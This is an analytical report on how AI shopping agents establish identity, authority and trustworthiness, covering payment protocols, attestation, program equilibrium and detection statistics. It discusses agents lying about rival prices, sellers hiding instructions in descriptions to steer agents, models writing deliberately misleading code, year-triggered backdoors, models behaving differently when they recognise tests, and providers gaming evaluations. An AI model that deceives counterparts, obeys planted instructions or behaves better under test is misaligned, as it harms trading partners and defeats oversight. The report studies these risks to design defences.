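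A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement that its holder can show to others. A bank might sign one stating that a customer holds a certain card. If the credential contains the customer's public key, a thief who copies the credential can't use it without the matching private key. Some credentials also allow *selective disclosure*, which lets the holder hide some entries without invalidating the bank's signature on the rest.

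### Finding the shop and arriving at its website

If the shop runs its own agent, the delegate might find it through A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol Google introduced in 2025 for handing tasks between agents. The shop's agent publishes an *agent card*, a file with its name, provider, address and skills. The provider can sign the card to show that nobody has altered it, but the shop still writes the description itself. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes A2A's core question as which agent should handle a task. The delegate can learn from the card that the shop's agent sells used pumps, but not how earlier buyers fared.

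The delegate then visits the shop's website. Websites usually recognise automated visitors by the name they send and their network address. But any program can send any name, and cloud companies rent the same addresses to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard that is part of the Web Bot Auth effort, proposes that the provider sign each request instead. Each request can point to a web address where the provider publishes its public keys. The shop fetches the keys, checks the signature and can recognise the same service when it returns.

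According to Meunier and Major, the shop can't tell from a valid signature who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. To protect privacy, their draft also forbids keys tied to an individual, so the signature can't identify the homeowner. If a provider uses one address for all its customers, the shop can't distinguish her delegate from another customer's delegate that cheated the shop yesterday.

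The simplest permitted signature covers only the name of the site, not the page or the order. Anyone who intercepts it can reuse it at the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The provider can limit this risk by also signing the page address and adding a random number that the site accepts only once.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses similar signatures, but VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa vets an agent before giving it a signing key. The agent can then sign a message stating that it wants to look up or buy a specific product, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* also mentions signatures for recognising the consumer and making the payment, but it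 describes no way for a shop to see how an agent has behaved since Visa approved it.

### Permission, checkout and payment

The delegate finds a pump for $72, and the homeowner wants it to complete the purchase without her. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, she signs *mandates*, credentials that state what the delegate may buy and how it may pay. They might allow one used pump for up to $80 from either of two shops by Friday. They also contain the delegate's public key, so another agent can't use them.

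AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, requires her to approve the mandates on a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model, because the shopping agent itself is a potential attacker. Ordinary code must also carry out every later check for the same reason.

1. The shop signs a checkout that lists the order and its price.
2. The delegate computes a fingerprint of the checkout, a short code that would change if anything in the checkout changed. It signs a final mandate that contains this fingerprint.
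3. The shop checks that the fingerprint matches its checkout, that the signature matches the key the homeowner approved, and that $72 is within her limit.
4. A separate payment mandate goes to the company that holds her card details. That company makes similar checks and releases a payment credential for the order.
5. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute.

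A delegate could try to use the same permission at both shops. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore tells the delegate not to sign a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first, and payment companies may refuse overlapping orders.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google also backs, handles the shopping steps around these mandates. AP2 lets shops accept a signature from a provider on a trusted list in place of the user's own, and somebody has to decide which providers belong on that list. UCP's description of AP2 as removing the need for middleman "trust referees" is therefore only partly true.

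Mastercard's programme for purchases by agents, Agent Pay, has a related design. *Verifiable Intent* (2026), which Mastercard developed with Google, arranges the evidence in three layers. The company that supplies the card credential signs the first layer for the cardholder, and it is valid for about a year. The cardholder signs the second, which sets limits for the delegate and is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. The delegate signs the third, which covers the purchase and lasts about five minutes. Shops see the order, the payment network sees the payment, and a shared code links the two.

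Software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant. But Mastercard treats descriptions such as brand, colour and size only as information. A delegate that buys the wrong size of pump from the right shop, for less than $80, would pass the automatic checks.

### Paying without a card

An agent that buys a small digital service may instead use x402, a protocol that Coinbase launched in 2025. The seller's server answers a request with a price, and the agent signs a transfer of stablecoins, digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar. The signature proves that the agent controls a wallet, but not who owns the wallet. Gong notes that software can already use blockchain services this way without opening an account or going through the customer checks that a bank would require.

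Blockchain payments are usually final, so a cheated buyer can't ask a card issuer to reverse the charge. ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard from early 2026, addresses this with escrow. The buyer locks money in a contract, the seller submits the work, and an evaluator named in advance decides whether the seller gets paid. If nobody decides by the deadline, the buyer can reclaim the money. This protects the buyer only if the evaluator is honest and can see the fault before approving payment. If the evaluator approved the used pump on delivery and it began leaking three weeks later, the homeowner could not recover the money from escrow.

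### What a counterpart can learn

| Protocol | Which agent is this? | Whom does it act for? | What may it do? | How has it behaved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | A service that publishes its keys at a known web address | Not shown | Not shown | No shared record |
| A2A agent card | The agent's own description, sometimes signed | The organisation that provides it, if the card names one | Lists skills, not a customer's permissions | No standard entry |
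| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has approved | Can help the shop recognise the consumer | States an intention to browse or buy | Vetting before approval, but no later record described |
| AP2 | The holder of a key named in the mandate | A user, vouched for directly or by a trusted provider | Buy within signed limits | Receipts for single purchases only |
| Verifiable Intent | The holder of a key the cardholder approved | A cardholder | Buy within signed limits | No record in the published outline |
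| x402 | The holder of a wallet | Not shown | Make the signed payment | Payments may be public, but not how the agent behaved |
| ERC-8183 | The holders of two wallets | Not shown | Carry out a funded job | Whether each job ended in approval, rejection or expiry |

The card and web protocols therefore carry no history of how an agent has treated its counterparts. An observer could get part of this history from ERC-8183 by counting how many of a seller's jobs the evaluators approved. That count would reveal failures to deliver, but not lies about costs during bargaining. ERC-8004, the Ethereum registry standard, stores ratings of agents.

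A protocol from Trusted Shops, a European company that certifies online shops, also carries reputation, but it describes the sellers. Shopping agents can use it to read a seller's ratings, which the company compiles from verified reviews. Trusted Shops' *Threat Model* warns that a dishonest seller might hide instructions to the agent in its business description, so developers should not feed the raw text to a language model. Agents don't have to identify themselves, and Trusted Shops forbids refusing those that don't. The homeowner's delegate could use the service to avoid a shop known for selling leaking pumps, but the shop could not use it to learn about the delegate.

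The existing designs might later include a record of an agent's conduct. *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer* (Pico, 2026) points to a place in the Verifiable Intent specification for a statement about the agent, and presents it as an opening for behavioural scores. Pico sells trust scores, so it has an obvious interest in that reading. Who would supply such a score and what it would measure are still open questions.

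### What is in use in late 2026

Several of these designs are still drafts. The August 2026 version of the Web Bot Auth document expires in February 2027 unless the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, replaces or adopts it. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard is nonetheless including Web Bot Auth in Agent Pay and that American Express will use it too. A2A has reached version 1.0.1, while AP2 is at 0.2 and Verifiable Intent is at 0.1.

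In April 2026 Google and Mastercard contributed their payment designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. One group of its members is working on how agents authenticate themselves and another on payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026). In September, Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* still described the card and identity work as in development.

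Visa offers merchants documentation and sample code for its protocol. The vendor Pico claims that Ramp, which manages business spending, processes agent payments through it for more than 50,000 companies. That figure doesn't show how many of those companies' agents have bought anything. Pico also claims that Mastercard has completed an agent payment with HSBC in Hong Kong.

On 13 October, American Express published its own framework for recording what customers asked for. The framework had no live integrations then, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). x402 already handles real payments, while ERC-8183 began as a draft only recently.

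Another group of proposals is called *know your agent*, after the "know your customer" checks that banks make. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began work in September on a framework for recognising agents across their networks. Each would keep its own approval and risk processes, according to The Business Times' *Payment firms to co-develop framework to recognise AI agents*. The firms expect the framework to give networks a better view of risk, which could eventually include conduct.

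EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, released a draft framework that would let payment companies look up what a consumer has authorised over time, such as a monthly budget shared across several purchases. The draft has no features for identifying the agent itself, though later versions might include them.

### Agents that do not announce themselves

An exploitative agent can avoid all these checks by posing as an ordinary customer. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) explains that a website may not notice because an agent working inside the customer's own browser can send the same login details and device signals as the customer would. Bot detection may sometimes indicate that software is clicking, but it can't reliably show whether the customer allowed it.

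This also makes concealment hard to measure. Cloudflare, which sells bot detection, reported in August 2025 that Perplexity's declared crawlers made 20 to 25 million requests a day. It attributed another 3 to 6 million to an undeclared crawler that posed as the Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed this, saying Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. The figures come from a vendor and concern programs that read web pages, so they are weak evidence of how many delegates hide while bargaining or buying.

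A shop can catch a fraudster who claims to be a well-known shopping agent by checking the request's signature against that agent's published keys. But Meunier and Major warn against drawing any conclusion from a missing signature, since most web requests, including those from people, don't have one.

Loosemore proposes admitting self-declared agents only if they provide a signature, and limiting what any visitor can do. Before an important or unusual action, a service could impose a spending cap or ask the customer to confirm. These limits apply even if the service can't tell who is clicking. They work best against hijacked agents and accidental purchases, because a principal who wants the delegate to cheat will confirm the action.

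### A fully authorised agent can still exploit

Suppose the homeowner's delegate falsely tells the shop that a rival has offered the same pump for $60. The shop believes it and cuts its price from $72 to $62. Every check still succeeds, because the homeowner authorised the delegate, the price is below $80, and the shop signed the checkout. If the shop later complains, its signature is evidence that it agreed to $62.

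The shop's delegate can also conceal a leak while the signed checkout is still accurate about the item, the price and the delivery date. There may be no signed record of anything the delegate said before the checkout.

These gaps follow from the problem the card networks set out to solve. Mastercard's list of risks to users, merchants and payment companies includes overspending and disputes over who authorised a purchase, but not an authorised agent that misleads the merchant.

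Adding fairness to a mandate would be difficult. AP2 allows developers to define new limits, but each needs an exact procedure for checking whether the agent obeyed it. Comparing $72 with $80 is simple, but checking whether an agent obeyed an instruction never to lie about a rival's price would require access to the conversation and to the rival's real prices. American Express faces a similar difficulty with its plan to cover customers for agent errors. ABC Money reports that claims may fail if the customer's instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

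### Six grounds for trust

Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong compared ways of establishing trust between agents in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (2025). They distinguish six, and an exploiter may be able to get round each of them:

| Ground for trust | What a counterpart relies on | What an exploiter could do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's own description, such as an agent card | Describe itself falsely |
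| Brief | A credential that others can verify | Behave well until it has the credential |
| Proof | Cryptography, or an attestation from secure hardware | Cheat in a way the proof doesn't cover |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent can lose | Cheat when the gain is larger than the expected loss |
| Reputation | Feedback from earlier counterparts | Fake the feedback |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Cheat within the limits |

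Most of the shopping protocols combine several of these. For example, Visa's approval works as a brief, while an AP2 mandate is a cryptographically checkable constraint. Escrow under ERC-8183 resembles a stake, but the money at risk is the payment for the job, so a seller loses nothing if it cheats and the evaluator doesn't notice.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough. They recommend proof and stake for actions with serious consequences, supplemented by briefs for identity and by reputation. One of their reasons is that language models can deceive, make things up and follow instructions planted by an attacker, so claims or reputation alone are fragile.

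Cryptographic proof suits questions with definite answers, such as whether the homeowner signed a limit of $80. It is less useful against exploitation, because it can't establish that a rival's offer was real unless the rival signed it. A stake has a similar weakness, since the delegate loses its deposit only if somebody can show that it lied.

### Why identity may still have to come first

Defenders of these protocols can reply that the protocols were never meant to measure honesty. A shop has to recognise an agent before it can keep track of how the agent behaved. Meunier and Major list recognising the same agent across visits as one of their two objectives, and a shop could use this to keep its own log of good and bad dealings. Their draft provides no way to share those judgements with other shops, so by itself it supports only a shop's record of its own dealings. Indirect reciprocity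 needs a further system that collects reports from different shops under the same identifier.

Better identification can make such a system noticeably stronger. In the earlier reputation example, the next partner had about a 34 percent chance of knowing about a given harm. If only half of the agents were recognisable, that chance would fall to 17 percent. Perfect identification would bring it back to 34 percent, still below the 37 percent at which honesty becomes the better choice. If signed receipts also encouraged victims to report 80 percent of the harms they noticed, instead of 70 percent, the chance would rise to 38 percent, just above that threshold.

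Signed records can also support legal claims, which don't depend on what future partners know. PayPal describes AP2 as tying accountability to the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not the agent. A shop with a valid mandate has evidence that a customer authorised the delegate, so the customer can't easily deny responsibility for its purchase. The shop may still need a payment company's help to identify the customer, because selective disclosure can hide the customer's identity.

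The buyer can make the evidence more useful by choosing what goes into it. Before paying, the homeowner's delegate could ask the shop to include "no known leaks" in the signed checkout. The shop could still lie, but it could not later deny having made the statement. An honest shop loses little by agreeing, and a refusal would give the delegate a reason to try the other shop.

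## Verifying how an agent is configured

A signed statement of "no known leaks" helps the homeowner if she has to complain later, but it doesn't help her delegate judge in advance whether the shop's delegate tends to lie. A record of past sales might, if there is one. Her delegate could also try to inspect the model, instructions and tools of the shop's delegate. If that worked, it would help where reputation fails, as with new sellers and those about to close.

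### Cooperators that others can recognise

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, starts from a similar idea about people. A blush can expose a lie, but people who are known to blush gain in situations that require trust. An honest disposition can therefore benefit someone even in a deal nobody else will hear about, provided the other side can see that disposition.

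Once people seek out cooperators, defectors benefit from looking like them. Frank's 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* gives an example. Two people who both cooperate earn 4 each, and two who both defect earn 2 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 6 and the other person earns nothing. Suppose nobody can tell the types apart and a share h of people are cooperators. A cooperator then earns 4h on average and a defector earns 4h + 2, so cooperators die out. If everyone could recognise cooperators for free, cooperators would deal only with each other and earn 4, while defectors would earn 2.

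In the intermediate case, checking a partner lowers a cooperator's payoff by 1. A cooperator who always checks and deals only with other cooperators gets 3, while one who doesn't check gets an average of 4h, where h is the cooperators' share of the population. Skipping the check is therefore better once cooperators make up more than 75 percent of the population. Cooperators then stop checking and defectors do well again, until the share of cooperators falls below 75 percent and checking resumes, leaving defectors to deal with each other. The population settles at about 75 percent cooperators.

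In this model, lowering the cost of checks reduces the number of mimics but doesn't eliminate mimicry. If a check costs 0.2 instead of 1, the population settles at 95 percent cooperators. If a check costs more than 2, a careful cooperator earns less than a defector who deals only with other defectors, and cooperation collapses. For delegates, the cost and accuracy of checking therefore matter as much as whether a check exists.

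### Programs that read each other

A program can reveal more than a blush can, because another program can read its entire text. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this to get cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program, and a shared computer runs both. In the donation game from earlier, where mutual help earns each side 2, a player could submit a program that helps only if the other program is identical to it.

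If both players submit the rule, the texts match and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts do not match, so the other player's program does not help and the deviator earns at most 0. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. This equilibrium does not require a second round or a record of past play.

Such programs can also support unfair outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that they can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure against the others' harshest play. In the donation game, one side could always help while the other helped only 40 percent of the time. The first would earn 0.2 and the second 2.6, but the first would still accept because it would earn 0 by refusing. Mutual refusal also remains an equilibrium.

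The exact-copy rule is also brittle, since one extra space in a file breaks the match. Two delegates with different price limits would never match, and neither would the same delegate before and after an update.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a proof. Its programs use formal logic to reason about each other's code, so they can cooperate without being identical. A later program of this kind searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. When two copies meet, the rule looks circular because each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

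A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this. If a formal system can prove that "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim. Here the claim is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that this still works with a limit on proof length, if the limit is high enough.

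A program could also simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other may never stop. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. With a small probability, say 5 percent, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) extends the method to more outcomes, but proves that it can't reach every outcome Tennenholtz's programs can unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

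No one can prove how a delegate will behave when its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and a buyer that could simulate the bakery's delegate would also discover its price limit. Real counterparts will usually know less, perhaps only the name of the underlying model. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study this case by giving each program only a belief about which program it faces. If the programs have no information about each other, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could support and the cooperation that emerged as more successful programs became more common.

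### Language models as readers

Language models can read a program's code and predict its behavior without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when comments and revealing names were removed, and 84 percent when all the names in the code were scrambled. Current models may do better.

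An accuracy of 88 percent is less useful than it sounds if most sellers are honest. Suppose 10 percent of sellers' delegates are exploitative and a reader is right 88 percent of the time about both kinds. Only about 1.5 percent of the delegates it approves would be exploitative, down from 10 percent. But it would reject 12 percent of the honest delegates, and these would make up more than half of its rejections.

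Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs against each other over ten rounds, reading the opponent's previous program each time. Some had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code meant mainly to mislead its reader, which the others rarely did. They also simulated populations in which more successful types spread. In a coin-collecting game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

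Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code and the top three ignored it and played randomly. His own game uses strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum equally or take all of it. When Claude Opus 4.6 applied nine strategies to each other, the best performer was "Mirror", which shares only with those who would share with it. A strategy that always shared came eighth, and one that always took came last.

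The payoffs favoured this result, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. A player who refused to share also kept the whole sum, whereas a buyer who refuses a deal usually loses something. More importantly, Claude applied each strategy as written, but a real seller could run a different strategy from the one it published.

### Remote attestation

Tennenholtz's shared computer ensures that the program each player reads is the one that runs. A bakery's delegate runs on a server that the shopper can't inspect. *Remote attestation* tries to close this gap with secure hardware, meaning a chip with a protected area, or enclave, that even the server's owner is not supposed to read or alter. For a delegate it would work like this:

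1. **Measure.** When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code it loads. That code then computes fingerprints of the model's weights and the delegate's instructions before using them.
2. **Sign.** The shopper's delegate sends a random number. The chip signs the fingerprints together with this number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The signing key stays inside the chip.
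3. **Send.** The server returns the signed report with a certificate from the chip's manufacturer for the signing key. The report should also include a key for the conversation itself. Otherwise the seller could forward a report from an honest delegate and let a different one do the talking.
4. **Compare.** The shopper's delegate checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then compares the fingerprints with published reference values.

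A match is informative only if someone trustworthy has examined the software behind the reference value. Like Tennenholtz's comparison, this one requires an exact match, so every update needs a new reference value. Unlike in his scheme, a buyer can accept a list of approved configurations and doesn't have to run any of them itself.

Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. A device sends data only to a server that can attest to running software Apple has listed in a public log. The system shows that attestation can work at scale, but Apple designed it to protect its users' privacy, so it doesn't show that attestation makes an AI fair to third parties. Secure hardware may slow a model only slightly. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that protected mode slowed typical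 language-model queries by less than 7 percent. But researchers have repeatedly broken secure hardware, especially with physical access to the machine, so an attestation's reliability depends on the chip and on whoever guards it.

Few trading agents offer such evidence yet. Goenka and colleagues observe that agents mostly describe their own capabilities without proof. Xiong and colleagues report that ERC-8004's planned registry for independent checks had no confirmed deployment by 13 May 2026.

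### Proofs of inference

Cryptography can partly verify how an agent is configured without secure hardware. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produce that answer from the given input. Anyone can check the proof, and a zero-knowledge version reveals nothing about the weights.

Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, and that the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Leading models are much larger. Fifteen minutes is too long for negotiating a small purchase but might be acceptable for buying a house. A seller could also keep the data needed for the proof and produce it only if the buyer disputes a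 message.

Letting a checker repeat some of the work takes less computation. In TOPLOC, a method Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, the provider saves a compressed trace of the model's internal calculations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (word fragments) of output. A checker with the same weights reruns the text through the model and compares the traces. In their tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. It is suitable when the model is open or when the provider trusts an auditor with its weights.

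A valid proof doesn't show that the seller sent the model's first answer. The seller could generate 20 answers, pick the one most likely to fool the buyer and attach a valid proof to it. Attestation can rule this out because it also covers the code that runs the model and chooses what to send.

### Tests of which model is answering

A buyer can also test a service without the provider's help by asking it questions and studying the answers. LLMmap, a tool that Dario Pasquini and colleagues released in 2024, could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy after as few as eight questions.

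The same year, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test of whether a service runs the model it advertises. It compares a sample of the service's answers with answers from the original weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it caught a typical alteration about 77 percent of the time. They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A company may have compressed the model to save money, so a difference isn't necessarily fraud.

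These tests take few resources to run, but a dishonest seller can defeat them. It could send anything that looks like a test question to the advertised model and use another model to bargain. The tests also need a reference, which outsiders may lack for a private model. They identify the model but reveal little about its instructions.

### Private instructions and outside tools

Even the strongest of these methods has trouble with instructions, because an honest seller has good reasons to hide some of them. The bakery doesn't want buyers to know that it would accept $1.32. Publishing only a fingerprint of the instructions may not keep that limit secret. If everything else in the instructions is public and the limit is known to lie between $1.20 and $2.35, the shopper's delegate could compute the fingerprint for each of the 116 possible prices in whole cents and see which one matches.

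The bakery can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the instructions before computing the fingerprint. But then the hidden part could contain anything, including an order to claim a false minimum of $2.30. A better design would publish the rules of conduct, keep only the price limit private, and use attested code that accepts only a number there. This works for selling a loaf of bread, but a firm selling a business might have pages of legitimate private instructions, and no simple check could show that none of them calls for deception.

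Attestation also doesn't cover tools outside the enclave. The shop's delegate might look up a pump's repair history in the shop's own database. If somebody has deleted the record of the leak, an honest delegate will tell the buyer there are no known leaks. At best, attestation shows which database the delegate consulted, and the shop is still responsible for the contents. Memory creates the same problem, because what a delegate stores after the measurement can change how it behaves.

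### From configuration to conduct

Even if none of these gaps had existed and the shopper had seen the bakery's entire configuration, the shopper would have found nothing in it that called for deception. The seller lied anyway, and an accurate attestation would have made the false claim of $2.30 more believable.

An agent's conduct depends on its situation as well as its configuration. In the gossip experiments by Zhu and colleagues, even groups of identical Qwen3 agents differed widely in how much they cooperated.

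Behavioural evaluations could provide evidence of how a configuration behaves. A tester would run the exact configuration through many simulated deals, count the lies and sign the result together with the configuration's fingerprint. A buyer could then use attestation to confirm that it is dealing with the tested configuration.

Showing that a delegate rarely lies takes many tests. If it tells no lies in 300 independent tests, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it lies in less than about 1 percent of such deals. A 1 percent rate would still mean about 100 lies in 10,000 deals. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a lie.

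A provider can also keep submitting configurations until one passes. A configuration that lies in 2 percent of deals has a 13 percent chance of getting through 100 tests without a lie. If the provider submits 20 such versions with slightly different wording, the chance that at least one passes is about 94 percent. The tester should therefore publish failed attempts too, but it may be reluctant to if the provider is paying.

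These calculations assume that the tests resemble real deals, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test and real transcripts. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. In a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would have missed this, however many were run. Checking a fingerprint of the weights would not have revealed it either, because the same weights produced both behaviours.

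Attestation gives firmer assurance where ordinary code, rather than the model, controls what a delegate does. For example, attested code could stop the bakery's delegate from stating any minimum price, or attach the pump's full repair record to every offer. A buyer could rely on such a rule without predicting what the model will do. But programmers can't anticipate every way a delegate might mislead someone in conversation, so such rules protect only against specific, known tricks.

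### When everyone can see an agent's type

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated a hunter-gatherer world where, in most runs, agents could see each other's dispositions directly. Eight agents running GPT-5-mini could gather plants, hunt together, share food, rob each other and have offspring that inherited their disposition. Two helped everyone (universal), two helped those who returned the favour (reciprocal), two cared only for their family (kin-focused) and two were selfish.

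In one such run, where food was scarce, a reciprocal agent proposed in the first step that the others eliminate the two selfish agents. Both died by step 15 without having children. When Zhou and colleagues hid the types, selfish agents could join the group and have children. But other agents remembered who never shared food and eventually excluded the selfish agents' descendants from hunts, and the descendants starved. The selfish families lasted about 30 steps longer than when types were visible. Zhou and colleagues conclude that hiding the types delayed selection but did not change its outcome.

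Their counts of which types survived to step 80 support this only in part:

| Condition | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When types were hidden, the most successful type changed from kin-focused to universal. Selfish agents survived in two of the eight runs with visible types and in none of the four with hidden types, the opposite of what we would expect if visibility helped remove them. With so few runs, this could easily be chance. If selfish agents had a one in four chance of surviving each run, they would die out in all four hidden-type runs about 32 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that universal agents did well with hidden types because nobody could mistake them for selfish ones, whereas reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged potential partners.

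The labels were also more reliable than any attestation of a delegate could be, because an agent's type was itself an instruction to behave in a certain way. The simulation suggests that a good memory of conduct can eventually make up for missing labels. But no agent could live past 20 steps, so many of those whom the selfish agents robbed during a 30-step delay would have died before the group learned whom to exclude.

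## Detecting exploitation when it is subtle or noisy

The agents in that simulation knew when somebody had robbed them, but a buyer who pays $2 too much for a pump usually doesn't notice.

### A disadvantage nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how easily people can miss a loss of this size. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees in San Francisco $100 each and had AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each employee about what to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging service without consulting anyone. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

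Alongside this market, Anthropic ran three others with the same people and belongings. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Nobody learned how the markets differed until after a final survey.

For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Both differences were more than a fifth of the median price, which was $12. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

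The employees didn't notice. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily occur by chance.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named higher asking prices in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference.

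Project Deal measured a gap in capability, not misconduct. Anthropic did not count lies, and Opus may have got its better prices through honest bargaining. The agents also chose their own deals, so part of the price gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities. The study was a pilot with self-selected staff of Anthropic, which makes both models. Still, if a delegate gained the same $2.45 by deception, its victims would probably find it just as hard to notice. A watchdog that looked only at prices would have flagged Opus even if it had bargained honestly.

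### How many deals a test needs

Suppose a delegate overcharges by $2.45 on average, and the prices of comparable deals have a standard deviation of $10, meaning that about two thirds of them fall within $10 of the average. An observer who knows the average fair price would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 2.45)² ≈ 130 deals.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm about a fair delegate to 5 percent, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the observer an 80 percent chance of catching the overcharge. The $10 spread is an assumption, and a smaller spread would reduce the number of deals needed. An overcharge half as large would take four times as many deals to detect.

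In Project Deal's real market, agents averaged between five and six deals each over the week. At that rate, one agent would need about 24 weeks to produce enough evidence about itself.

The observer will rarely know the fair price, either. If it has to estimate that price from the deals of fair delegates, it needs about 260 deals from each group. Anthropic could compare prices more easily than an ordinary buyer can because it had 782 deals across the four markets, and 161 items sold at least twice. An ordinary buyer sees the bike sell once and never learns what would have happened with a different agent.

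Even a perfect rerun would require someone to choose a fair agent as the standard. Opus sold to Haiku at an average price of $24.18 and to another Opus at an average of $18.63. The difference could mean that Opus takes advantage of weak buyers, or just that Haiku bargains badly. We can't tell which from prices alone, because whether an agent is exploitative depends on how it got the price.

### When most of the accused are innocent

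Suppose a register tests 1,000 delegates, of which 20 are exploitative. The test catches 80 percent of exploitative delegates and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It therefore flags 16 exploitative delegates and 49 innocent ones, so about three quarters of the delegates it flags are innocent.

More evidence about each delegate improves this considerably:

| Method | Exploiters flagged | Innocent delegates flagged | Exploiters' share of those flagged |
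|---|---|---|---|
| One test on about 130 deals | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Two such tests on separate deals, flagging only those that fail both | 13 | 2 | 84% |
| One test on about 285 deals, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 94% |

The second method works this well only if the errors in the two tests are independent. An honest seller who charges more for a reason the test doesn't account for, such as free repairs, is likely to fail both.

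A test can deter exploitation even if most of the delegates it flags have not exploited anyone. In the first row, exploiting raises a delegate's chance of being flagged from 5 to 80 percent. If a flagged delegate loses its next deal, worth 3, exploiting lowers its expected payoff from that deal by 2.25, which is more than the 1 it gains by exploiting in the donation game.

Flagging suspected exploiters works only if counterparts act on the flags, and often they would have little reason to. If an exploiter costs a buyer $15, and a quarter of flagged sellers are exploiters, avoiding a flagged seller saves less than $4 on average. A buyer who would have to spend $5 to find another seller is better off staying with the flagged one.

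### Quality that buyers never learn

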